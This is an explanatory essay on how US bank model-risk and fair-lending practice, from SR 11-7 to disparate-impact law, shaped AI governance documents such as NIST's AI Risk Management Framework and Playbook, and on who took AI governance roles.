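# How banking-trained risk managers are shaping corporate AI governance

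## What model risk and fair-lending teams do in a bank

AI governance is the set of policies, roles and checks by which an organisation oversees the AI it builds or uses. The field is young and borrows from older ones, including privacy law, cybersecurity, safety engineering and bank supervision. Since 2011, US banks have followed common federal guidance on checking their quantitative models, and they have specialist teams to do it. Other specialists in the same banks test lending for discrimination. Some of these specialists, and more of their methods, have moved into AI governance. How much influence they have had is an open question, and the answer depends on who counts as banking-trained. Here the term means anyone who has worked in a bank's risk or compliance function or examined banks for a regulator. Consultants and software vendors who only advised banks or sold to them are a separate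 group.

Model risk and fair-lending teams both examine the same credit score, but they apply different standards. Model risk teams list, check, limit and monitor a bank's quantitative models, and their main concern is whether a model works. Fair-lending teams start from anti-discrimination law, so a model that works well can still fail their review.

### From a nine-page bulletin to SR 11-7

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out general principles for checking models in its May 2000 bulletin, *Model Validation*. The bulletin responded to cases in which managers had relied on wrong price or exposure estimates, or read too much into a model's results, and seriously damaged their bank's reputation and profits. In many more cases, the OCC said, banks had avoided large losses only by luck.

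The OCC wanted banks to have an independent person review each model's logic, and to compare the model's results with those of other models. Once a model had been in use for a while, the bank was to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The agency also worried about tampering, because a small change to an assumption about future interest-rate volatility can make a bank's exposure look smaller or a losing derivatives position look healthy, and senior managers will rarely spot it. Best practice was therefore to document every change, send it for independent review, and allow only approved staff to access the code. Change control in banks arose from concerns about fraud as well as statistical concerns.

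Model errors became more serious in the following years, because new international capital rules, known as Basel II, allowed banks to use their own rating and scoring models to work out how much capital to hold against losses. Banks had long used scores to decide on loan applications, as the OCC (2006) noted in the programme for a workshop on validating them, but an error could now also leave a bank holding the wrong amount of capital. In *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, the slides for the workshop's closing session, Levonian described validation as a process that the bank runs for itself, not a "pass-fail" test.

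The guidance that made model risk management standard came in April 2011, after the 2008 crisis. It looks like a response to the crisis, and the trade publication Risk.net treated it as one in *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, which gave banks' recklessness with models as the regulators' motive. In *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis*, Brown, McGourty and Schuermann (2015) also say that failures of model risk management contributed to the crash. They were consultants at Oliver Wyman, a firm that advises banks on risk.

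The supervisors' own review of the crisis put more weight on other causes than on bad models. *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), by the Senior Supervisors Group, focused on funding and on firms whose business collapsed if they could not keep borrowing. The accompanying New York Fed press release, *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (2009), listed weaknesses in governance, incentives and internal controls. The 2011 guidance does not mention the crisis. It credits "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years", and a footnote traces it to the 2000 bulletin and to bank capital rules. Most likely, the crisis widened an existing discipline and gave supervisors a reason to press it harder.

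That guidance is the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). It is known as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The OCC (2011) told national banks that it replaced the 2000 bulletin. The new guidance went beyond validation, the subject of the older text, to cover everything from how developers build a model to what the board of directors hears about it. The two agencies defined model risk as the "potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs". Under this definition, even a sound model carries risk, because it can do great damage if a bank applies it to customers or products it wasn't designed for.

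SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, but it led to "substantial compliance investment" by banks, particularly in validation cycles, documentation and the organisation of model risk teams, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a third bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which excludes generative and agentic AI.

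### One credit score, from inventory to revalidation

A hypothetical bank wants a new score to decide who gets a credit card. It follows the steps in the 2011 guidance, along with a few practices that banks have added.

The score first gets an entry in the inventory, a firm-wide list of models in use, in development or recently retired. The entry records what the score is for, which products it covers, where its data comes from, who is responsible for it, any restrictions on its use, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid.

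The bank then assigns the model a risk tier. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to match their effort to a model's materiality, meaning how heavily the bank's decisions and finances depend on it. They didn't prescribe tiers, but banks commonly use high, medium and low. A score used in every card approval ranks at the top, while a model that forecasts branch queues ranks near the bottom and gets a light review.

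The developers then document the score in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with it can understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. The agencies wrote that developers who know a model well "may not appreciate" the value of documentation, and they advised banks to reward people for doing it properly.

Model validation is a review of whether a model is sound, performs as intended and stays within its limits. Validators start with conceptual soundness, checking whether the design makes sense before they look at results. They ask why the developers chose some variables and rejected others, and whether the data resembles the people who will apply. It may not if the developers built the score on customers who walked into branches and the bank plans to market the card online. Validators also make small changes to the inputs. If a tiny rise in an applicant's existing debt changes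 the score sharply, the model is unstable. They also enter extreme values to find the point at which the results stop making sense.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, which for the card score means checking predicted defaults against actual ones. The agencies wanted several tests because each misses some kinds of error. A score can rank applicants correctly, with the riskiest at the bottom, and still underestimate how many of them will default once a recession starts. A test of absolute accuracy would catch this error, which a ranking test would miss.

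Before launch, though, the score has not been used on anyone. The developers can hold back some old data and test the score on it, but the agencies said explicitly that these holdout tests do not replace back-testing, which compares forecasts with results from a period the developers did not use. Defaults take months or years to show up, so in the meantime the bank watches early-warning measures, such as the share of new customers who miss their first payments. The bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have paid.

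Approval usually comes with limits. The validators might approve the card score for consumer applications below a certain credit line but forbid its use for small businesses. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the score, or should use it only under tight constraints, until the developers fix it. Risk staff can grant a temporary exception, but it should have a deadline.

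After launch, staff monitor the model. They check that the data still arrives correctly and that nobody has altered the code without permission. They compare the score with an outside benchmark, such as data from credit bureaux. They also count overrides, the cases in which a loan officer decides against the score. The model often needs rebuilding if the override rate is high or if the officers' decisions keep turning out better than the model's.

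At least once a year, someone reviews whether the score still works as intended and whether the existing checks are enough. This review can be short and may only confirm earlier work. The bank also fully revalidates the model at a fixed interval and validates it again after any material change. When developers adjust the score, the bank compares the old and new versions against the same real outcomes. If the new version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one.

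Much the same applies when the bank buys its score from a vendor, except that the vendor may refuse to show how the model works. The bank then relies on tests it can run from outside. In 2000 the OCC rejected the idea that a commercial model needs no checking because it has "met the market test", and reported that banks that validated vendor models often found material processing errors. Most companies that use advanced AI also rent it from someone else, so the way banks check vendor models is relevant to them.

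### Effective challenge and the three lines of defence

All these steps depend on someone being able to say no. The term for this is effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to force changes. The Federal Reserve and OCC broke it down into incentives, competence and influence, and the card score shows why a bank needs all three.

Suppose a validator finds, three weeks before launch, that the score understates defaults among applicants with short credit histories. The validator needed competence to find the problem and the right incentives to report it, because someone whose bonus depended on card sales might have let it pass. Whether the launch is delayed depends on the validator's influence. The head of the card division outranks the validator, has a marketing campaign booked, and can call the problem minor. The agencies wanted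 validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings higher, and a boss with enough stature to get the problems fixed. As evidence of influence, they proposed a record of actual cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation.

Banks cannot rely on a model's users alone to challenge it. Users know the business and complain when a model hurts them, but the agencies observed that they are less likely to question a result that works to their advantage, and that they may take favourable results as proof that the model carries little risk. Such results can mislead in a credit boom, when almost every lending model looks good.

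Banks usually organise the work as three lines of defence: the business owns a risk, a separate function oversees it, and internal audit checks both. The phrase does not occur in SR 11-7, which speaks of ownership, controls and compliance and then deals with internal audit in a section of its own, but the division of labour is close to identical. For the card score it looks like this:

| Line | Who holds the role | Work on the card score |
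|---|---|---|
| Business | Head of the card division, as model owner, with the developers | Builds and uses the score, reports changes, answers for its performance |
| Oversight | Model risk team; fair-lending compliance usually sits here too | Validates the score, sets and monitors limits, can restrict its use |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Check that the inventory is complete, that validation happens on time, and that validators have real standing |

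Auditors are supposed to judge whether the system of validation is sound, not redo the validation. An auditor who has helped to validate models should stay out of that judgement. Senior managers run the model risk framework, and the board is ultimately responsible for it.

The separation between developers and validators is looser than the table suggests. Under the 2011 guidance, developers could do some of the validation work, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. The agencies cared more about what the reviewers did and the results than about reporting lines.

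Examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve also read the validation reports. John Dugan, then head of the OCC, said in a news release that its examiners took advice from quantitative experts on staff but made the final judgement themselves (OCC, 2006). A validator who lost an argument with the card division knew that an examiner might read the file. Most companies outside banking have no equivalent outside examiner.

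The guidance describes what banks should do, but it doesn't show that they did it well. *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling* gives a glimpse of the early years, when power over models had moved away from traders, model risk teams were under severe strain, and some had trouble finding the right staff.

### Fair lending: treatment, impact and a three-step argument

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 made it unlawful for a lender to discriminate by sex or marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been in charge of since 2011.

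Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. A credit card score that used the applicant's sex as an input would be an example, as would one that used postcodes because someone at the bank knew they were correlated with race. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a legally protected group, even if nobody intended it to. For example, a minimum income for a credit line applies to everyone but may exclude women more often than men.

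The second idea, the "effects test," came from employment law. *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned a power company that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements kept out Black workers at higher rates, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work. The Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 could prohibit such rules whatever the employer's intent. When Congress widened ECOA in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve added the test to Regulation B the following year.

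The argument in a disparate-impact case goes in three steps. Imagine that the card score gives points for years spent at the same address.

1. The challenger shows a disparity: the score turns down members of a protected group disproportionately. The adverse impact ratio, which compares two groups' approval rates, is one common yardstick.
2. The lender offers a business justification. People who move often default more, it might reply, and it would need the figures to prove it.
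3. The challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or rule that serves the same business need with a smaller gap between groups. Perhaps a record of rent payments predicts default just as well.

Fair-lending staff test their own bank against this argument before an outsider raises it. They read the list of variables for anything that might stand in for race or sex. They also compare approval rates between groups. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race outside mortgage lending, so staff have to estimate it, typically from surnames and addresses. If they find a gap, they ask the business to justify the variable behind it and ask the developers to look for alternatives. The justification often rests on the validators' evidence that the variable predicts default, so the two teams need each other's files. Their goals can also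 conflict, because a change that narrows a gap may make the model somewhat less accurate.

The legal basis for fair-lending work changed in 2026. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, ECOA no longer recognises the effects test. The CFPB also deleted a comment warning lenders that neutral factors in a credit score could be open to challenge. Its main argument is that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws whose wording refers to the effects of an action, and ECOA has no such wording. It also fears that lenders worried about statistical gaps will consider race and sex when they set policy, which the Act forbids.

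Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal. Opponents read ECOA's text the opposite way from the CFPB and cited the legislative history and nearly fifty years of consistent interpretation. Many added that effects-based claims matter more as lenders turn to AI, presumably because a complex model can discriminate without anyone intending it to. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows such claims, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces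 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Disparate impact still applies to some lending. The Supreme Court upheld it for housing in 2015, so home loans remain exposed under the Fair Housing Act. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that the federal change affects credit cards, car finance and personal loans, which would include the imaginary card score. States can also set their own rules. New Jersey has a disparate-impact rule, which the mortgage industry has asked a federal court to strike down. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the lenders argue that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices, which is much the same worry as the CFPB's. A fair-lending analyst in late 2026 can therefore use the same method as before, but the legal reason to use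 it depends on the product and the state.

### Three assumptions, and how frontier systems differ

A frontier system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the leading edge of capability, together with the tools and software around it. It might be an assistant that searches the web and drafts contracts, or an agent that writes and runs code. Its most obvious difference from a credit score is its output. Under SR 11-7, something counted as a model only if it produced quantitative estimates, and a frontier system mostly produces prose, code and actions. The agencies said in a footnote that more qualitative methods deserve their own rigorous controls, but didn't specify them. The deeper differences concern three assumptions behind bank methods.

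One assumption is that a model stays the same between approved changes and that its uses are few enough to list. The agencies still required monitoring because markets and customers change. The assumption was reasonable for the card score, which had one purpose, a known set of inputs and locked code, and gave the same applicant the same score each time. A frontier system has no single purpose to write in the inventory. Its developer may update the model, the company that rents it may rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools, and its users bring tasks that nobody listed. It can also give different answers to the same question.

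Model risk teams also rely on being able to state harm as a loss. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that model risk "is ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". When a credit card scoring model fails, borrowers default, the bank records the losses, and it can hold extra capital against future errors. The bank therefore has both a motive to find errors and the records to measure them. But a person wrongly refused a card suffers a harm that never appears as a loss in the bank's books. With frontier AI systems, most harm could go unrecorded in the developer's accounts. If a criminal uses one to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage, and the developer may record no loss. Developers also have no past losses from which to estimate the gravest harms they worry about, such as a system helping someone build a biological weapon.

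The last assumption is that unfairness shows up as a gap in outcomes between groups. Lending suits this idea unusually well because the decision is yes or no, everyone agrees that approval is the better outcome, and the bank knows who applied, even if it has to guess their race. Much of what a frontier AI system does lacks these features. When it explains a diagnosis or drafts a reference letter, nobody is approved or refused, and the person it treats badly may be someone other than the user. If it writes a slightly colder letter about one candidate than about another, counting approvals will not reveal the difference.

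How badly each assumption fails depends on what the model is used for. When an employer uses a frontier model to sort job applications into interview and reject, most of the conditions found in a bank are present, including a fixed purpose, decisions that can be counted and a list of applicants. Almost none of those conditions hold if the employer gives the same model to its staff as a general assistant.

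## What AI governance documents took from bank guidance

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes voluntary standards, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a guide to managing AI risk for organisations of any kind. It has four parts, called functions. Govern covers a company's policies and roles, Map covers the setting in which it uses a system, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers its response to the risks it finds. Congress had ordered the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST spent 18 months drafting it with feedback from government, industry and civil society, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024).

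NIST puts its practical advice in a companion Playbook, which gives suggested actions, questions for companies to answer in writing, and further reading on each point. Readers can use the reading lists to check how much of the advice came from banks.

### Twenty-four citations to bank supervisors

Each of the nineteen subcategories in the Govern part of the Playbook has a list headed "References". The lists contain 106 entries in total, counting repeated works each time they appear. The table below puts each entry in one category. Articles about privacy or cybersecurity go under those subjects, and "academic" covers the remaining journal articles, conference papers and preprints, a few of which are borderline cases.

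| Kind of source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Bank supervisors | 24 |
| Academic papers | about 22 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 |
| Everything else, such as technical standards, company guides and think-tank reports | about 49 |

The 24 bank citations refer to only five documents. NIST cites the OCC's 2021 handbook on model risk management nine times and SR 11-7 eight times. Guideline E-23, the Canadian bank supervisor's 2017 counterpart to SR 11-7, appears three times. The OCC's statement of its risk appetite and a 2021 proposal from US supervisors on outside suppliers appear twice each. If each work is counted only once, the bank share of entries falls from 23% to about 6%. NIST's staff had not read widely in bank regulation and kept returning to the same few texts.

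The citations appear in twelve of the nineteen subcategories, and in four of those NIST cites nothing else. Two of the four deal with AI that a company gets from an outside supplier, one with the responsibility of senior executives, and one with how feedback and risk tolerance shape decisions about a system. NIST seems to have found no other guidance on suppliers that it wanted to recommend.

Counting different lists would make another source look more influential. The Playbook also has lists headed "AI Transparency Resources", which accompany the questions for companies to answer. Sixteen of the nineteen include the AI accountability framework from the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and none includes a bank document. Across both kinds of list, the GAO has 19 entries and the bank supervisors have 24. Bank guidance is also most relevant to Govern, because SR 11-7 covers roles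 and policies at length, so its share is probably lower in the Playbook's other three parts.

These citations show that NIST's staff knew the bank documents and thought them worth recommending, but not that any company acted on the recommendation. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that companies are free to ignore the framework and that NIST does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Colorado's original AI Act gave the framework some legal weight by recognising it as a basis for a defence in court. But the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

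### How NIST adapted bank practices

The model inventory is the most openly acknowledged borrowing from bank guidance. NIST calls inventories "a common element of traditional model risk management approaches" and cites the relevant page of the OCC handbook. It prefers an inventory of every system, or at least of the high-risk ones. Banks record a model's purpose and limits, whereas NIST mostly suggests IT details such as links to source code, data dictionaries, contact details and incident response plans. A company could follow these suggestions closely and still have no record of what a system must not do.

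NIST also advises companies to manage the people who test AI systems separately from the people who develop them. It says independent testers help counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon a project after spending heavily on it. SR 11-7, E-23 and the OCC handbook are three of the five references for this point.

NIST discusses the three lines of defence and effective challenge together, under the heading of safety culture. It observes that some industries use three or more lines, that this may be impractical for smaller organisations, and that their leaders can build a strong risk culture by other means, such as effective challenge. In a bank, however, separate lines are part of what gives challengers standing, so NIST is suggesting an alternative that partly depends on the structure it would replace. A few lines later, the suggested actions treat the relationship in the usual way,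 listing the three lines as one way to achieve effective challenge. They list model audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as alternatives. Under that wording, a company could rely on red-teaming alone, even if the testers had no power to delay a launch.

NIST's definition of effective challenge also leaves out the bank supervisors' requirement about incentives. It describes a "culture-based practice" of questioning by experts with authority and stature, which keeps the requirements for competence and influence. The Playbook addresses incentives elsewhere, in advice to counteract confirmation bias and market pressure, but a reader who looks up only the term would miss the problem of a validator whose bonus depends on card sales.

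NIST's guidance on documentation draws on both banking and machine-learning research. It wants companies to record a system's business justification, its assumptions and limits, and the alternatives they considered, which would all be familiar to a bank model validator. The references list SR 11-7 and the OCC handbook first, then "model cards" and "datasheets", short standard descriptions of models and datasets that machine-learning researchers devised for their own field.

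Seven subcategories have no references to bank guidance. NIST relies on its own cybersecurity guides for incident response, and on privacy scholars, research institutes and Microsoft for impact assessments. Its advice on listening to outsiders includes rewarding people who report flaws (bug bounties) and consulting communities that a system may harm. Elsewhere it suggests ways for people to contest a decision or opt out. Model risk management was of little use here because it has no role for applicants whom a model turns down.

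### How bank practice reached NIST

Writers had been recommending SR 11-7 to technology companies for several years by then. Around 2019, an article from O'Reilly, a publisher for programmers, went through the guidance section by section and concluded that much of it suited any company putting machine learning into its products. It emphasized independent validation teams and catalogues of models, and raised a problem that few machine-learning teams had considered, the combined risk from many models that depend on one another. Besides the bank guidance, it described a plan by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, to approve a learning system before sale and then monitor it without approving every change.

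Companies with a commercial interest made the same case. *The Three Lines of Defense Against Model Risk*, a white paper by the software vendor Fairly that Microsoft hosts on its website, urges other industries to copy banks. It argues mainly that a bad model in aviation or shipping can kill people, while a bank's losses are recoverable. That is a reason for those industries to take model errors seriously, but it doesn't show that bank methods would catch the errors, and aviation has a long safety tradition of its own.

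Bank guidance reached NIST more directly through a working group called AIRS, which started in New York in early 2019 and grew to about 40 people from banks, technology companies and universities. Its paper, *Artificial Intelligence Risk & Governance*, dates from about the end of 2020, and the Wharton School's AI centre hosts it. Five of the twelve authors worked at banks. The paper proposes an inventory that records each system's purpose, restrictions, owners, developers and validators, which is nearly the same as the inventory in SR 11-7. It describes the three lines of defence as normal practice in finance and says the second and third lines need enough expertise to challenge the first. It also describes disparate impact and the search for less discriminatory alternatives.

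The AIRS paper cites SR 11-7 only once, in a note about definitions. People who work in banks don't need to cite the rules they work under. Counting references would therefore wrongly rank the paper as less influenced by banking than NIST's Playbook, and could hide bank influence in other documents too. Much of the paper's account of risk comes from computer security instead, and concerns attackers who poison training data or steal a model.

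Two of the AIRS paper's authors, Andrew Burt and Patrick Hall, later worked on NIST Special Publication 1270, a report about bias. Both had posts at software and advisory firms when the AIRS paper came out, so on that evidence they count as advisers and vendors, not as banking-trained. They are named as authors on the final version, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), but not on the June 2021 draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues).

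Between the two versions, NIST took public comments. One letter came from civil rights, consumer and technology groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance. The letter (NFHA, 2021) pointed NIST to SR 11-7 and to the procedures that bank examiners use for fair lending, and argued that the legal tests for treatment and impact "translate well" to AI. It also described the fair-lending tests that careful lenders already run on their models. Some of the groups recommending bank methods to NIST were therefore campaigners who spend much of their time criticising lenders. They also criticised model risk management, and wanted "model risk" to cover discrimination against consumers as well as financial loss to the industry.

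The final report has a new section on law, which NIST (2022) says it wrote in response to comments about consumer finance, housing and employment. NIST does not name the commenters, so the section cannot be attributed to the NFHA letter alone. The section explains disparate treatment and disparate impact. A footnote gives the four-fifths rule, taken from guidelines on hiring, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. NIST also warns that comparing groups can miss discrimination against disabled people, because a disability may cause an applicant to fail a test even when the group as a whole does well.

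NIST then reused some of this wording in the Playbook. Both documents define disparate impact as a neutral policy or practice that "disproportionately harms a group based on a protected trait", and both note that tests for bias "are not applied uniformly within the legal context". The influence of fair-lending and employment law can therefore be traced from the public comments of 2021, through the bias report, to advice for companies in every industry.

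Governance advice was a small part of the bias report. NIST described the report's core message as a call to look beyond data and algorithms to the social setting in which people build AI. *NIST Special Publication 1270* (Catenacci, 2022) summarises the governance advice as monitoring, documentation, accountability, sorting systems by risk, and giving users ways to report errors. Banks do most of these things, but so do hospitals and chemical plants. Without a shared phrase or a citation, the resemblance does not establish where an idea came from.

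Banks also lobbied NIST directly. In comments on a draft about explaining AI decisions, the Bank Policy Institute (2020), which represents large banks, stressed that risk management and governance processes are critical to trust in AI. When NIST began work on the framework, the Bank Policy Institute (2021) wrote again and opened its letter with the industry's "strong history" in the field. In early 2024 the American Bankers Association suggested to NIST that the banking approach might be a solution for other industries, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes suggestions to NIST on generative AI governance* (2024).

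It is hard to say what the letters achieved. Technology companies also commented on the framework's first draft, through the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2022). Banks recommended their risk management practices to other industries but wanted looser guidance for themselves. In a later letter to the White House science office, the Bank Policy Institute called the 2011 model risk guidance ill-suited to modern AI and blamed outdated supervision for delaying useful tools, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

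### Cybersecurity, management standards and product safety

Bank guidance supplied much of the Playbook's advice on internal control, but NIST took the framework's structure from its own earlier Cybersecurity Framework, which had five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) likens the AI framework's functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) to these, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* adds that both frameworks divide their functions into subcategories in the same way. NIST has since drafted a profile on cybersecurity and AI that builds on both frameworks, according to the National Law Review.

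A company that adopts the framework organises all its work in a cybersecurity pattern, with bank ideas supplying some of the content. The reference count doesn't reflect this, since bank supervisors have 24 entries and cybersecurity has five.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has no obvious origin in bank guidance. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes it from ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality management and information security, with clauses on leadership, planning, operation, evaluation and improvement. ISO requires internal audits in all its management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and those used in factories, so the requirement need not have come from banks, though it may resemble a bank's third line of defence.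 The drafting committee's records might still show that people from banks took part.

The EU AI Act derives from product safety law. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must first try to eliminate them through design, then control what remains, and finally give users the information they need. Makers of medical devices and machinery follow the same sequence. The provider must also assess whether the system meets the rules before putting it on the market, a feature that NFHA admired in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Bank guidance has no equivalent requirement, since a bank approves its own models and an examiner may look at the file later.

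The EU AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, but the reasons given in the 2021 proposal were access to essential services and the danger of discrimination, not possible losses to lenders. The Act also lets banks meet some of its requirements through procedures that EU financial law already imposes on them, which spares them duplicate work but leaves everyone else's duties unchanged. The available texts suggest that bank influence is strongest in the United States and in the parts of AI governance that concern internal control. The European rules and the international standard would probably look much the same if SR 11-7 had never existed.

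### The 2026 framework for finance

NIST is now revising its framework and will update the Playbook after that. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST notes on the framework's page. This instruction applies directly to the Playbook's subcategory on diverse teams, which cites no bank documents. The guidance on inventories and independent testing is less likely to change. The passage on disparate impact might be kept, since it describes the law and does not promote diversity, but the administration has been cutting back disparate-impact rules elsewhere.

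The revision will also have to address NIST's eight citations of SR 11-7, which supervisors have replaced. The consultancy CRA (2026) identifies the new texts as SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13. In them, the Federal Reserve and OCC are more cautious about generalizing practices. They write that what works at one bank may be inappropriate at another with different risks, or with a different use for the same model. If so, a bank's practices are even more likely to be inappropriate at a software company.

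The older wording is still spreading. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) reprints selected Playbook passages as guidance for developers of general-purpose models, including frontier systems. A developer who follows it may adopt a practice that began in banks without having read any bank documents.

NIST's scheme has also gone back into finance. On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which more than 100 financial institutions helped develop. The lawyers Mushahwar and Rippe (2026), in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, describe the framework's core as a matrix of 230 control objectives that turn NIST's principles into specific controls. These cover data, model development, validation, monitoring, suppliers and consumer protection. A questionnaire matches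 the controls to a firm's stage of AI adoption, and a reference guide of more than 400 pages gives examples of the evidence an auditor might accept.

Much of this is familiar to banks, which were validating models independently, checking for drift and testing for bias before NIST recommended these practices to everyone else. The new framework adds controls on the accounts that software agents use and checks on whether a model has memorised clients' data, which a model risk team in 2011 would not have handled. The Cyber Risk Institute hosts the documents and also worked on the framework, which fits alongside NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Model risk management is therefore no longer the only source of rules for AI, even in banking.

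The framework's return to finance also changes how binding it can be in practice. Mushahwar and Rippe expect examiners to treat the 230 objectives as a checklist, asking who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. This is a forecast from lawyers whose firm advises on such matters, and they acknowledge that federal oversight may be less aggressive than before. Even so, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute urged NIST in March 2026 to keep its advice on AI agents voluntary, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026).

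## Who took the AI governance jobs: careers, job adverts and surveys

A company can use bank methods without employing anyone from a bank. For example, a privacy lawyer who reads NIST's Playbook can set up an inventory of AI systems and arrange independent testing. Whether people left banks for AI governance jobs is therefore a separate question, and there is less evidence on it. That evidence consists of a few people's public careers, one large study of job adverts, and several surveys on who is in charge of AI governance. The adverts and surveys describe jobs rather than the people who hold them.

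### Patrick Hall and the advisers

Patrick Hall, who worked on the AIRS paper and NIST's report on bias, also lists NIST's AI framework and its 2024 profile for generative AI among his publications. He spent almost none of his career in a bank, so he is not a good example of bank training reaching AI governance.

Hall's *Curriculum vitae* lists his first data job at SAS, a statistics software company, where he worked from 2012 to 2016. He then spent four years at H2O.ai, which sells machine-learning software. There he managed tools that explain a model's decisions and test it for discrimination, and he led technical sales of responsible machine learning to US financial firms. In 2019 he co-founded BNH.AI, a small law firm specialising in AI risk, where his work included auditing models. He now runs a consultancy that audits systems in consumer finance and at large technology companies. He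 also teaches at George Washington University, where his research supports the NIST framework.

The only bank on Hall's CV is M&T Bank in Buffalo, for which he led a team of five students on a project in 2011 and 2012, during his master's degree, and built models for credit-risk work. Building models as a student is very different from validating them in a risk department, so Hall belongs with the advisers and vendors.

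The distinction matters because the two groups probably learn different things. Someone who sells testing tools to banks learns the tests, the paperwork and the law very well, but is less likely to have sat in the meeting where a validator tells the head of the card division that the launch has to wait. NIST's definition of effective challenge leaves out the validator's incentives, and a former validator might have noticed this sooner than an adviser. This is a guess, and many people worked on the Playbook.

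Hall is also hard to classify by subject. He has written on machine learning and US fair-lending law, and on how to protect models from attackers. A cybersecurity magazine published his and Andrew Burt's guide to planning for AI failures. Anyone counting careers would have to put him in a single category, and any obvious choice would leave out much of his work.

The bank employees who worked on the AIRS paper advised other industries without leaving their jobs, so a study of job moves would miss their influence.

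### Appointments at AI developers

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, appointed Ben Bernanke to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, notes that critics still question the arrangement. Although Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve when it issued SR 11-7, he falls outside the definition of banking-trained because he is an economist who did not examine banks himself or manage risk inside one. His contribution to the trust is more likely to draw on his experience of handling a financial crisis than on model validation.

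A month later Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions* (Dastin, 2026) links the appointment to the company's difficulties with government policy. The post is a policy role with no obvious connection to risk or compliance work.

Neither appointment is evidence of who checks models inside Anthropic. Both made the news because Bernanke is famous and Cuéllar's post was new. Validators who leave banks to test models at AI companies don't get that kind of coverage, so press reports are a poor guide to how many have made that move.

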